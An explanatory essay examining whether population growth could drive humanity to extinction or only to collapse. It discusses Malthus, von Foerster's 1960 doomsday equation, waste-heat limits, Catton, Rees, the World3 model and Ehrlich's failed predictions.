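# Could population growth drive humanity to extinction, or only to collapse?

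## What is being asked: growth, collapse and extinction

The idea that population growth could destroy humanity is the extreme form of an older worry that people multiply faster than the food, water and other resources they live on. Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, wrote the classic statement of that worry in 1798. The biologist Paul Ehrlich revived it in 1968 with *The Population Bomb*, which predicted mass famine. Both wrote mainly about hunger and early death. Whether population growth could also cause extinction is a separate question, because even an enormous death toll can leave many people alive.

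About 8.3 billion people are alive in 2026. If 99.99% of them died, 830,000 would remain.

| Share of humanity that dies | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.15 billion |
| 90% | 830 million |
| 99% | 83 million |
| 99.9% | 8.3 million |
| 99.99% | 830,000 |
| 99.999% | 83,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 |

A loss of 90% would return the world to roughly its mid-eighteenth-century population. Each row below that one represents the loss of nine tenths of the survivors in the row above. Four such tenfold cuts would reduce humanity from 8.3 billion to 830,000. They would account for almost all the deaths, but it would take nearly six more cuts to reach a single person.

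This arithmetic doesn't show whether 830,000 scattered people could feed themselves and raise children. Luisa Rodriguez examines that question separately in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020). In one of her three cases, 99.99% of people die, and she considers what would happen to the about 800,000 survivors over the following generation.

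### Crash, collapse and extinction

A population crash is a rapid fall in population that stops short of extinction. The term applies whether a tenth of the population is lost or nearly all of it, and regardless of what happens to governments or industry.

Civilisational collapse is the worldwide loss of large-scale government, trade and industry, in which many people die but some survive. Under Rodriguez's more exact definition, nearly all of the world's critical systems (industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government) must fail together and stay down for more than six months. The EA Forum's entry *civilizational collapse* gives a looser definition, which also counts a drastic, lasting and worldwide fall in population on its own.

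The choice between these definitions matters because a population crash may not cause a collapse. Rodriguez considers a catastrophe that kills half of humanity but leaves roads, power lines and the climate intact. She strongly suspects that some regions would keep their critical systems running, since four billion people would survive to run them. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a book about rebuilding civilisation, thinks collapse is likely at that death toll or even a lower one. People who share his view often argue that the global economy has given up robustness for efficiency. This disagreement makes sense only if collapse means more than a large fall in population.

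An unrecoverable collapse is one after which people survive but never rebuild an advanced civilisation. The philosopher Toby Ord lists it with extinction and permanent dystopia as one of three kinds of existential catastrophe. The EA Forum's entry *Existential catastrophe* adds that a collapse counts as existential only if it is both global and irreversible. A global collapse from which humanity recovers is a global catastrophe but not an existential one. People living through a global collapse could not know which kind it was, because their descendants might rebuild in five hundred years or never.

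Extinction is the death of every human being, or a fall to so few that the species dies out, possibly long after the event that caused the fall. In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the possible causes, Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the very wide range of environments people inhabit, leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce, and outpace the human ability to learn about the threat and respond. A famine that empties every large city meets none of these conditions if fishing villages and hill farms survive.

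### Why the last one per cent matters

The best-known argument for distinguishing collapse from extinction, even though both would be terrible, comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) in *Reasons and Persons*. He compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believes most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thinks the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

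His reason is how long humanity's future could be. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If that possible history were a single day, what has happened so far would fill a fraction of a second. A war that kills everyone would end this history, which one that kills 99% would only interrupt. Parfit expects two groups with different values to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would agree because extinction would prevent the happiness of future people. Others, who care little about total happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, would agree because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie ahead.

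The argument depends on two assumptions that can be questioned. The first is that the survivors would rebuild. If the surviving 1% never did, the lesser war would also destroy much of what Parfit values, especially for those who prize science and art. This is why existential-risk researchers place unrecoverable collapse beside extinction. The second assumption is that people who do not yet exist count. Anyone who weighs only the deaths of people now alive will rank the gaps the other way round, because at today's numbers the lesser war would kill about 8.2 billion people and the greater war a further 83 million. For such a person, whether overpopulation would end in collapse or in extinction matters much less than whether it would end in either.

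### How populations grow

A population grows exponentially when it adds the same percentage every year, so that the yearly increase swells along with the total. In symbols,

dN/dt = rN,

where N is the number of people, t is time and r is the growth rate. The solution is N(t) = N₀eʳᵗ, with N₀ the starting number. Such a population doubles in a fixed time, equal to the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by r. A handy approximation is to divide 70 by the percentage rate: growth of 2% a year doubles a population in about 35 years, and growth of 1% in about 70.

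If today's 8.3 billion people grew by 2% a year for 350 years, the population would double ten times and reach about 8.5 trillion. Each person would then have about 17 square metres of land, including deserts and ice sheets. After another 350 years, there would be more than fifty people on every square metre. A lower growth rate would only postpone this, so exponential growth on one planet must stop, although the arithmetic does not determine how.

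The simplest model of growth that meets a limit is the logistic equation,

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K),

in which K stands for the carrying capacity. When N is small beside K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As N approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth dies away. Take r as 2% and, purely for illustration, K as 10 billion. A population of 1 billion then grows by 18 million a year, one of 5 billion by 50 million, and one of 9 billion by 18 million again. At 10 billion growth is zero. If the population somehow stood at 12 billion, it would shrink at first by 48 million a year, and then more and more slowly as it sank back towards 10 billion.

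A logistic population that starts below K rises toward it without ever passing it or crashing, so the model is a poor guide to disaster. Modeling a crash requires adding something the equation leaves out. One candidate is a delay, so that births and deaths respond to the limit only some time after the population has crossed it. Another is a K that falls because of what the population does to its surroundings.

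Carrying capacity is the largest population an environment can support indefinitely, given a technology and a standard of living. In Gretchen Daily and Paul Ehrlich's definition, quoted in the web essay *Ecological Overshoot*, the area must support the population without losing any of its ability to do so in future. Technology and standard of living are included because people, unlike most animals, change both what they can extract from land and what they expect from it. The sociologist William Catton, in a passage reproduced on the website Resilience, grants that knowledge and organisation let people draw more from the same land. He warns that this makes carrying capacity hard to calculate but not infinite, and adds that the carrying capacity of a given piece of land must fall as the standard of living rises. No single figure can therefore hold for all times and ways of life, and published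 estimates differ widely.

A population is in overshoot when it exceeds carrying capacity by using up stocks faster than they renew. Suppose that rain refills an aquifer fast enough to grow food for one million people, but farmers pump enough to feed three million. While the water lasts, nobody goes hungry and the region looks prosperous. When the wells run dry, the land can feed only one million, or fewer if years of irrigation have left salt in the soil. A population's present size is therefore weak evidence that the environment can go on supporting it, and overshoot can lead to a crash that carries numbers below the original carrying capacity.

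### Malthus's argument

Malthus argued that population, when nothing checks it, grows geometrically (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), while the food supply grows at best arithmetically (1, 2, 3, 4, 5). Population must therefore press against the limits of the food supply, and something must hold population back. He distinguished preventive checks, such as late marriage, which reduce births, from positive checks, such as disease, war and famine, which shorten lives. In the 1807 edition of his *Essay on Population*, Malthus wrote that lack of food is the ultimate check, but the immediate one only during actual famine. At other times, the immediate checks are the customs and diseases that scarcity seems to cause, and anything else that weakens people and kills them early.

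Malthus's theory predicts misery and death, but not extinction. The checks he describes "keep down the number to the level of the means of subsistence", leaving a poor and sickly population whose deaths roughly match its births. Positive checks that come from scarcity also weaken as people die, since each death leaves more food and land for everyone else. For extinction to follow, some further cause would have to keep killing people after the crowding was over. This might be lasting damage to the land or the climate, or a war that begins over resources and continues with weapons whose effects don't depend on food shortages.

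### Two questions that are easy to confuse

People arguing about overpopulation often confuse the question of what would happen if growth went unchecked with the question of whether it will. Unchecked growth here means growth that is not slowed by choice, policy or rising death rates. This is a hypothetical assumption, and it cannot hold for ever on a finite planet. If people do not have fewer children, more of them must eventually die young. The conditional question is therefore how such growth would end and how far the population would then fall. The forecasting question is whether humanity is on that path at all, and evidence about birth rates answers it.

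ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, an essay on a historian's blog, calls Malthus's reasoning "inescapable" for anyone who accepts his premises and allows him unlimited time, but it rejects the premises. Malthus was writing as Britain entered the demographic transition, the shift from high to low death and birth rates. Death rates fall first, so population grows rapidly until birth rates follow. He mistook this temporary surge for a permanent law. One can accept this account and still think that a population would come to a terrible end if it did keep growing, but the arithmetic of doubling does not show that the growth will continue.

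Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which draws on United Nations projections, gives a population of 8.30 billion for 1 July 2026 and growth of 0.83% for the year, or about 69 million people. At a constant 0.83%, the population would double in about 84 years. But Esteban Ortiz-Ospina (2026) reports in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* that the growth rate fell from a peak of more than 2% a year in 1963 to below 1% by 2020, and he concludes that the increase is not exponential. UN demographers expect the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to an announcement carried by Scoop, *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024).

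There are four main views on where population growth leads. Some people believe it could end in extinction. Others expect a collapse that leaves survivors. A third group holds that growth limits itself before either can happen. A fourth sees population mainly as a risk factor, which makes other catastrophes more likely or harder to survive but would not destroy humanity's future by itself. Much of the disagreement is about whether birth rates will stay low and what determines how many people the Earth can support. Anyone who argues that growth could cause extinction must also explain when a crash would leave no survivors, and whether the survivors of a collapse would die out.

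## The case that growth could end the species

People who think population growth could kill everyone give two reasons. The physical argument is that endless growth on a finite planet must eventually create conditions that nobody can survive. The ecological argument is that too large a population could ruin soils, water and the climate so badly that people would keep dying after growth had stopped. The physical argument is more exact, and its best-known version includes a specific date, 13 November 2026.

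### The doomsday equation

The date comes from *Doomsday*, a 1960 article in the journal *Science* by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Mora and Amiot were his students at the University of Illinois.

They started from the logistic model, in which crowding slows growth. They granted that it fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes, which compete for a limited supply of food. But people can talk to each other and cooperate, so a larger population may form better coalitions, develop better technology and hold off natural hazards more effectively. Von Foerster and his students therefore let the growth rate rise with population:

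dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k),

where a and k are constants to be found from the data. If k is exactly 1, the equation becomes dN/dt = aN², and 6 billion people grow by twice the percentage that 3 billion do.

Under dN/dt = aN², 1/N falls by the same amount, a, every year, so it reaches zero on a definite date, when N becomes infinite. Under exponential growth, 1/N keeps halving but never reaches zero, so N stays finite.

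To find the constants, von Foerster and colleagues gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the curve that lay closest to them. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7%. The exponent, 0.99, is k, and because it is so close to 1, each doubling takes about half of the time left before the end date. The doubling that began in 1960 would take 34 years, the next 17 and the one after that between 8 and 9. An infinite number of doublings would fit in before the end of 2026.

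| Year | Population from the formula | Actual population | Time to double, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 34 years |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 19 years |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 3.5 years |
| Mid-2026 | 480 billion | 8.3 billion | 2 months |

For three decades the real population was slightly higher than the formula predicted. Stuart Umpleby's *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* reported this in *Science* in 1987, and *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Brad Willms, found that it was still true in 1994. Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) puts the turning point at about 1993, halfway to the predicted date. After that the real population fell below the prediction, and by 2020 the formula gave more than three times the actual number of people.

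The formula's fit to two thousand years of history and three further decades is weaker evidence for doomsday than it may look. To support the formula, Von Foerster and his students calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They themselves needed to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation. But that 4% is a share of the years since Christ. The formula has population reaching infinity at doomsday, so an infinite number of doublings still lay beyond their last observation. They also ran the formula backwards for fun, and it put the first human about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe.

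The curve was biologically impossible well before its end. In the mid-twentieth century the Hutterites, a religious community in North America, grew by about 4% a year, one of the fastest natural growth rates on record. From 2002 onwards, the formula has the whole world growing faster than that. At the start of 2026 it has the population doubling in about five months. Roughly one person in four is a woman of childbearing age, so each of these women would have needed to bear about four children in that time. The crush would also have come implausibly late, because the formula leaves everyone more than a square metre of land until about ten hours before the end.

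### What the authors meant by it

The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Cohen also noted that von Foerster's paper gives the end date an error of plus or minus five and a half years, or from mid-2021 to mid-2032, so an uneventful 13 November 2026 is little evidence against the formula. The population count is much stronger evidence. Even if the end date moves to mid-2032 and the rest of the formula stays the same, it gives a population of about 31 billion for mid-2026, far above the actual figure.

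Von Foerster almost certainly did not expect the human race to end in 2026. Time magazine reported in 1960 that he did not, and that he used the equation to draw attention to the trouble that accelerating growth would bring. Luis Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him. According to Rocha, von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to forecast an adaptive system by assuming that past trends will hold, and to get humanity to act on population growth before scarcity forced it to.

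Even so, the joke was hard to spot. The historian Alan MacEachern (2026), drawing on von Foerster's private papers in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, reports that von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, defended the article in print without ever admitting to a joke, and then never wrote about human population again. Von Foerster and his co-authors first planned to have humanity "choke" to death, but later changed this to "squeezed". When *Science* sent him a reply it meant to publish, he mistook it for an attack and wrote a withering answer, which he had to revise in a hurry when he learned that the letter was a spoof.

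The paper's subtitle makes the prediction conditional on population growing as it had over the previous two thousand years. Newspapers and magazines have often left out this condition. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026), for example, presents the paper as a forecast of human extinction and calls it dead wrong. The paper contributed to this reading by also claiming that doomsday could be predicted to within about ten years.

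Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, but the end of the article is mostly about reducing births. Von Foerster and colleagues called for a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. In 1960 this would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. They mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on larger families as possible means. A pregnant woman in Nova Scotia, whose letter MacEachern found in the archive, wrote to von Foerster that the problem would soon solve itself if women could have only the children they wanted. The world's birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level without any global authority bringing this about.

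### Standing room and waste heat

The failure of the doomsday equation doesn't refute the physical argument, because that argument doesn't need growth to accelerate. Ordinary exponential growth is enough if it lasts. A population growing 1% a year multiplies by about 21,000 in 1,000 years. Today's 8.3 billion people would become about 174 trillion, more than one person for every square metre of land.

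Emigration to other planets would not help for long. In 1975 the German astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner calculated what would happen if humanity kept growing at about 2% a year by settling them. The settled volume would have to grow at the same rate, so its edge would have to move faster as it expanded. By about the year 2500 settlers would need to travel at the speed of light, though they would be only about 50 parsecs (160 light years) from Earth. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, repeated the calculation with recent growth rates of roughly 1% and got a date between 2900 and 3400.

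On Earth, heat would become deadly before space ran out completely. The physicist John Fremlin made this point in *How Many People Can the World Support?*, published in *New Scientist* in 1964. He assumed that people would solve every problem of food, water and housing, and that their numbers would keep doubling every 37 years, roughly the rate at the time. He calculated that humanity would reach its final limit, set by how fast the planet can radiate heat into space, in about 890 years. By then, 60 million billion people would live in 2,000-storey buildings covering land and sea, with 120 people for each square metre of the Earth's surface. A human body gives off about 100 watts, so 120 people would produce some 12,000 watts per square metre, about fifty times the sunlight that the Earth absorbs on average. To shed this heat, the outer surface of the buildings would have to be at about 400°C,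 even without counting any machinery.

More recent calculations start from energy use instead of bodies. Nearly all the energy people use, whatever its source, ends up as heat, and better efficiency does not change that. Mullan and Haqq-Misra balance the heat that the Earth gives off against the sunlight it absorbs plus the power that people use. Human power use now adds only about one part in ten thousand. To become dangerous it would have to grow about a thousandfold, to 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, which would warm the planet by about 12°C. They take that as the most that people could endure. From the growth in energy use since 1850, they calculate when the limit would arrive:

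| Yearly growth in energy use | Basis for the rate | 12°C of warming, no solar power | 12°C of warming, solar power only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | World trend, 1975–2015 | 2370 | 2430 |
| 2.6% | World trend, 1850–2015 | 2290 | 2330 |
| 7% | Western economies around 1970 | 2120 | 2130 |

Solar power would delay the warming by only a few decades because dark panels absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected. Panels as reflective as the ground would avoid the warming, but at growth of 2% to 2.6% they would cover the whole planet between about 2350 and 2460. In *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam found that if energy use on an Earth-like planet grows by about 1% a year, the planet becomes uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of that growth.

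These dates depend on growth in energy use, which can continue even if population stops growing. If only population grew, and energy use per person stayed at its present level of about 2,400 watts, the 12°C limit would allow about 9 trillion people. Humanity would reach that number after about 700 years of 1% annual growth.

Warming of 12°C would also not necessarily mean extinction. The figure comes from Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber (2010), who studied the heat and humidity that a human body can survive. They found that warming of 11 to 12°C would bring lethal conditions to the regions where most people now live. This would be an unprecedented catastrophe, but people could still survive outdoors in cooler regions. Waste heat is also unlikely to cause extinction because it depends on how much power people are using at the time. If heat killed half of them, the survivors would use less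 power and the planet would begin to cool.

Mullan and Haqq-Misra do not present their dates as forecasts of extinction. They put "doomsday" in quotation marks and define it loosely as a time by which civilisation must change course. They also draw an illustrative alternative curve in which energy use levels off at 2,000 exajoules a year, a few times the present amount, and stays well below the heat limit.

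### From ecological ruin to the last death

The ecological argument requires far less growth, because its supporters think that today's population, or one slightly larger, is enough to destroy the conditions people depend on. The difficulty is in showing that this destruction would kill everyone.

In 2010, Frank Fenner, an Australian microbiologist who helped eradicate smallpox, told *The Australian* that humans would probably be extinct within a hundred years. He blamed population growth and unrestrained consumption, and thought it was already too late to change course. He expected climate change to get much worse and more wars over food to break out as the population rose to 8 or 9 billion. He compared humanity's likely fate to that of the people of Easter Island.

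Fenner outlined how growth and consumption would damage the climate and lead to hunger and war. He did not explain how wars over food would kill people who lived far from the fighting and grew their own, though it would be unfair to expect a full argument in an interview. Easter Island does not show how collapse would lead to extinction either, since people were living there when Europeans first landed in 1722, and their descendants live there now.

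The Commission for the Human Future, a group of Australian scientists and other citizens, considered a wider range of threats in its report *Surviving and Thriving in the 21st Century*. According to *Impacts of population one of ten greatest threats to humanity*, an article by Population Matters, a British group that campaigns for a smaller population, the Commission listed population growth among ten catastrophic risks. The others include global heating, the loss of natural resources, food insecurity, nuclear weapons, pandemics and dangerous new technologies. The Commission warned that decisions in the next few years could lead to "collapse and even extinction".

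The Commission holds that population growth at current levels makes every other threat on that list worse, and that the rise in numbers since 1950, together with overconsumption, drives them all. On this account, population growth kills people through famine, disease or war, and whether anyone survives depends on how deadly those are. Population Matters relays no explanation of how any of the ten threats, or all of them together, would kill everyone, so "even extinction" comes with no cause beyond those given for collapse.

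The Australian science writer Julian Cribb describes the early part of this path in more detail. In a 2026 essay, he calls population growth the greatest threat to the next generations. He cites an estimate by the ecologist Corey Bradshaw and colleagues that the Earth can support only about 2.5 billion people in the long run. On this view, the world exceeds that number by using up natural resources faster than they are replaced. Cribb's figures for feeding one person for a day include 12 kilograms of topsoil, 950 litres of water and 1.6 litres of diesel. Soil, water, forests and fish would eventually run short, and food would become scarce and expensive.

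Cribb argues that population growth could lead to collapse, but he does not claim that it would lead to extinction. He says humanity can either reduce its population voluntarily towards 2.5 billion or let collapse do it. If that figure is right, the Earth can support 30% of its present population. A crash could take the population well below 2.5 billion, because people would already have damaged the land. But for the population to fall even to 83 million, the damage would have to destroy about 97% of the capacity that Cribb thinks the Earth has.

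### Whether growth would stop first

The main objection to the physical argument is that crowding raises deaths, so growth stops long before the planet becomes unlivable. The order in which a growing population would reach the limits supports this objection. Mullan and Haqq-Misra estimate that, on a vegetarian diet with no waste, present farmland at 2012 yields could feed about 17 billion people. If yields kept rising and farmers planted all the land on Earth, it could feed about 400 billion. The table shows how long today's population would take to reach each limit if it grew 1% a year.

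| Limit | Population | Years of growth at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Food from present farmland at 2012 yields | 17 billion | 70 |
| Food from all land, with yields still rising | 400 billion | 390 |
| 12°C of waste heat at present energy use per person | 9 trillion | 700 |
| One person per square metre of land | 149 trillion | 985 |
| Fremlin's heat limit | 60 million billion | 1,590 |

Hunger would limit population growth centuries before heat did. Unless people found a way to make food without farmland, a population that outgrew its harvests would start to shrink at 17 billion or at 400 billion, and would never reach 9 trillion. The physical argument assumes unchecked growth, so it leaves out the hunger that would come first. It proves that such growth can't last, but not that it would kill everyone.

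Von Foerster answered that people had always found the technology to feed themselves, and that for two thousand years larger populations had grown faster than smaller ones. Events since 1960 support the first claim, as food production kept up and death rates fell. But growth slowed because people had fewer children, so neither the doomsday equation nor a simple model of crowding deaths describes what happened.

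Fremlin's imaginary world illustrates one way to rescue the physical argument. If technology kept pushing back the limits on food and space, everyone would eventually live inside a single artificial system that fed and cooled them, with no fishing villages or hill farms left outside it. A breakdown of the cooling could then kill everyone, which no famine in the present world could do. This route from growth to extinction is coherent, but it requires many centuries of growth, a population millions of times larger than today's, and a system built without independent parts that could survive a failure elsewhere.

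A better reply from defenders of the ecological argument is that damage can arrive after growth has stopped. Rising deaths protect a population only if they come early enough. When a society is using up an aquifer, the depletion doesn't raise its death rate while the pumps still work. In some mathematical models with this kind of delay, the population falls to zero. To cause human extinction, the damage would have to continue even as the number of people causing it fell, and it would have to reach the most remote survivors.

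Warming from greenhouse gases meets the first condition far better than waste heat, since carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries after the people who released it are dead. Mullan and Haqq-Misra note that it could bring 12°C of warming by about 2300 if the highest projections are right and governments keep failing to control emissions. The second condition is harder to meet. They think human emissions are unlikely to cause a runaway greenhouse effect, which would make the whole planet uninhabitable. Even without one, they think extreme heat, or a second disaster striking a world already weakened by warming, could threaten humanity's survival. The link to population growth is also loose, because total emissions depend on how much fossil fuel each person burns as well as on how many people there are. A population that had stopped growing could still cause the same warming.

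## The case that growth ends in collapse with survivors

Most writers who fear population growth on ecological grounds expect hunger, disease and war to bring down industrial civilisation and kill much of humanity, but to leave between a hundred million and a few billion people alive. The best known are Paul Ehrlich, William Catton and the Canadian ecologist William Rees. A 1972 book, *The Limits to Growth*, turned this view into a computer model, which other researchers have since checked against the data.

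### How far numbers would fall

Paul Ehrlich spent more than fifty years describing how a collapse would begin, but said much less about where it would end. In *Can a Collapse of Global Civilization be Avoided?* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2013), he and his wife Anne argue that a worldwide collapse "appears likely" for the first time in history. Earlier collapses, such as that of the Classic Maya, were regional, and societies elsewhere carried on. A global collapse might start with a "small" nuclear war, or come gradually as famines, epidemics and shortages made governments lose control and countries fought over what was left. Either way, the Ehrlichs write, the familiar world would disappear "regardless of survivors or replacement societies", a phrase that allows for survivors without estimating how many.

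The Ehrlichs' case rests mainly on food. Modern farming needs a stable climate, fast transport, and fertilisers, pesticides and fuel from fossil stocks. Irrigated land makes up about 15% of farmland but yields some 40% of the grain, and in many important regions farmers are pumping groundwater too fast. The Ehrlichs also argue that each additional billion people does more environmental damage than the last. In *Circling the drain*, a 2022 article about the loss of other species, Paul Ehrlich and two fellow ecologists warned that unless people cut birth rates and wasteful consumption, growth would continue "until global civilization collapses", but they did not say it would continue until humanity died out.

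Catton explained why a population could look secure shortly before a crash. In *Overshoot* (1980) he distinguished two ways people have raised the number of humans the Earth can feed. Takeover means seizing land from other species or peoples, as farmers do when they clear a forest, and the gain lasts as long as the soil does. Drawdown means using up a stock that took millions of years to form, such as coal or oil. Catton called the extra capacity, which lasts only until the stock runs out, "phantom carrying capacity".

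Roughly half of humanity, for example, eats food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, and factories make nearly all of it with natural gas or coal. By Catton's accounting, some four billion people therefore depend on phantom capacity. But the process needs hydrogen, which factories can also get from water with electricity, at a higher price. If they switched before gas ran short, that part of the capacity would not be phantom. Catton expected a crash that some people would survive. His last book, *Bottleneck* (2009), takes its title from the biological term for a severe but temporary drop in a population.

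In *The Human Ecology of Overshoot* (2023), Rees recasts Catton's idea as population biology. Populations of large, slow-breeding animals usually stay close to the carrying capacity of their habitat, because hunger, disease and enemies push their numbers back whenever they rise. Medicine and fossil fuels weakened those checks on people, and the human population grew from one billion in the early 1800s to eight billion in 2022. Rees thinks the boom can happen only once, because fossil fuels don't renew. They still supplied 82% of the world's primary energy in 2021, and he cites analysts who say the world should prepare for as much as 50% less energy. Less energy would mean less food, which would lead later this century to what Rees calls a population "correction".

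Rees thinks extinction is unlikely without a nuclear holocaust. In a collapse, the population would fall until the survivors could live within the Earth's reduced carrying capacity, for which he cites estimates from 100 million to three billion. His worst case is a billion or so survivors living at a Stone Age level, though he puts a question mark after the billion. Even 100 million would be 1.2% of today's population, or about as many people as lived three thousand years ago.

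Like Malthus, Rees expects the population to stop falling because deaths from scarcity ease off once fewer people share what is left. He adds that rich countries might be insulated for a time, and that the rural poor and remaining indigenous peoples are better prepared than city dwellers for life without industry. But he also warns that warming could set off irreversible changes hostile to human life, and if those continued after the crash, a smaller population would not stop them. He doesn't explain why such changes would spare 100 million people, so his minimum is a judgement about how bad the damage will get.

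### The five quantities of World3

Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote *The Limits to Growth* at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, a group of industrialists, scientists and officials concerned with the world's long-term problems. Their model, World3, treats the whole Earth as a single place and simulates five quantities that affect one another from 1900 to 2100.

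| Quantity | What changes it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Births and deaths | How much food and output there is per person |
| Industrial output | Investment, less the wearing out of machines | Supplies for farms and hospitals, resource use, pollution |
| Food | Land, fertiliser, machinery, pollution | Life expectancy |
| Non-renewable resources | Use by industry, so they only fall | How much capital it takes to extract more |
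| Persistent pollution | Industry and farming, less natural absorption | Harvests and life expectancy, after a delay |

Population and industry can each drive their own growth, because more people have more children and more factories make more machines for building factories. Deaths and the wearing out of machines slow this growth. Other links in the World3 model keep shifting the balance between growth and loss. For instance, higher incomes lead people in the model to want smaller families, so it includes the demographic transition.

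In their "standard run", the modellers assumed that the world would go on working much as it had up to 1970. Population, food and industry all grow through the twentieth century. Industry uses the richest ores and most accessible fuels first, so it must spend a growing share of its capital on extraction and has less to invest elsewhere. Eventually investment can't replace machines as fast as they wear out, and industry starts to shrink. Farms then get less fertiliser and fuel, and hospitals get fewer supplies. Food per person falls, life expectancy drops and deaths overtake births.

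Giving the model twice the resources doesn't prevent this. Industry grows for longer, and pollution builds up until it cuts harvests and lifespans.

### Why delay turns a levelling-off into a crash

A population that responded to limits at once would slow down as it approached them, as in the logistic equation. Suppose instead that it responds to the crowding of τ years earlier:

dN/dt = rN(t)(1 − N(t − τ)/K).

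The outcome depends on the growth rate r multiplied by the delay τ. If the product is below about 0.37, the population rises smoothly to the carrying capacity K. Between about 0.37 and 1.57, it overshoots K and settles there after swings that gradually shrink. Above about 1.57, the swings never die out. At a growth rate of 2% a year, these thresholds correspond to delays of about 18 and 79 years.

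Delays of decades are realistic. Today's children will have their own children in twenty or thirty years, so a population keeps growing long after families shrink. In World3, pollution takes about twenty years to have its full effect, so by the time the harm shows, people have emitted another twenty years' worth.

The delayed equation alone makes the population swing around a fixed carrying capacity, K. For a lasting collapse, exceeding K must also lower it, as happens in World3. While the model's population is too large, it uses up ores and fuels and wears out farmland, leaving less to support people afterwards.

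Graham Turner, an Australian physicist who has studied the standard run closely, says its industrial output per person starts to fall in about 2015 and its death rate starts to rise in about 2020. Its population falls from about 2030, by around half a billion people a decade. A loss of 3.5 billion over seven decades would leave roughly four billion people in 2100, about as many as in the mid-1970s.

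The curve stays well above zero partly because the causes of death in World3 weaken as people die. Fewer people share the food, and a smaller industry pollutes less. (Some much simpler models, such as HANDY, do reach zero.) But the World3 run stops in 2100 with the population still falling, so it does not show where it would settle. World3 also leaves out war, as its creators later pointed out. The Ehrlichs consider nuclear war the quickest and surest route to collapse, and Rees makes it the one exception to his view that humans would survive. The figure of four billion survivors therefore reflects shortage and pollution, but not any wars they might cause.

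### Checking the model against the data

Turner published the first thorough comparison of *The Limits to Growth* with real data in 2008. He compared figures for 1970 to 2000 with three of the book's runs: the standard run, one with very successful technology, and one in which humanity deliberately stabilises its numbers and output. The standard run came closest to the data. He reached the same conclusion in 2014 with another decade of data.

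Gaya Herrington, a Dutch sustainability researcher, repeated the exercise in 2021 with four runs from a later version of the model. The best matches were the run with doubled resources and the run with strong technology. In both, growth in industry and food halts within a decade or so and then reverses. The decline is moderate in the technology run but ends in collapse in the doubled-resources run. Rees describes the later tests more pessimistically, saying that the two best-fitting scenarios both lead to "subsequent declines and collapse".

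In 2023, Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3's parameters to fit the historical data as closely as possible, then ran the model forward. The simulation still showed overshoot and collapse. The new settings mainly raised most of the peaks and delayed them by a few years.

These studies show that World3 described half a century of growth well, unlike most forecasts from 1972. They could not test the collapse, because nearly all the data predate the turning points. The model's runs also look much alike until about 2020, so a good match up to then is little evidence for collapse over mild decline. The doomsday equation matched population growth for three decades after its publication and then failed completely. Nebel and colleagues' result has a further weakness, because they changed the model's numbers but kept the structure that produces the collapse.

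Two of the five quantities are also hard to measure. Nobody knows how much of the world's non-renewable resources is left, and no single figure measures persistent pollution. Turner and Herrington had to use stand-ins, such as remaining fossil fuels and carbon dioxide in the air. The choice matters because a larger estimate of remaining resources makes the standard run fit worse and the doubled-resources run fit better.

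### The forecasts that failed

Ehrlich's best-known prediction was wrong. *The Population Bomb* opened by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Later editions extended the period into the 1980s. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere did kill a few million people in the 1970s, about a hundredth of what he expected. He also wrote that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate, but it fell from about 13 per thousand people in 1968 to about 11 in 1980. He doubted that India could ever feed itself, yet within a decade it was growing nearly all its own grain, largely because of the new crop varieties of the Green Revolution. In 1990 he lost a bet with the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals would rise.

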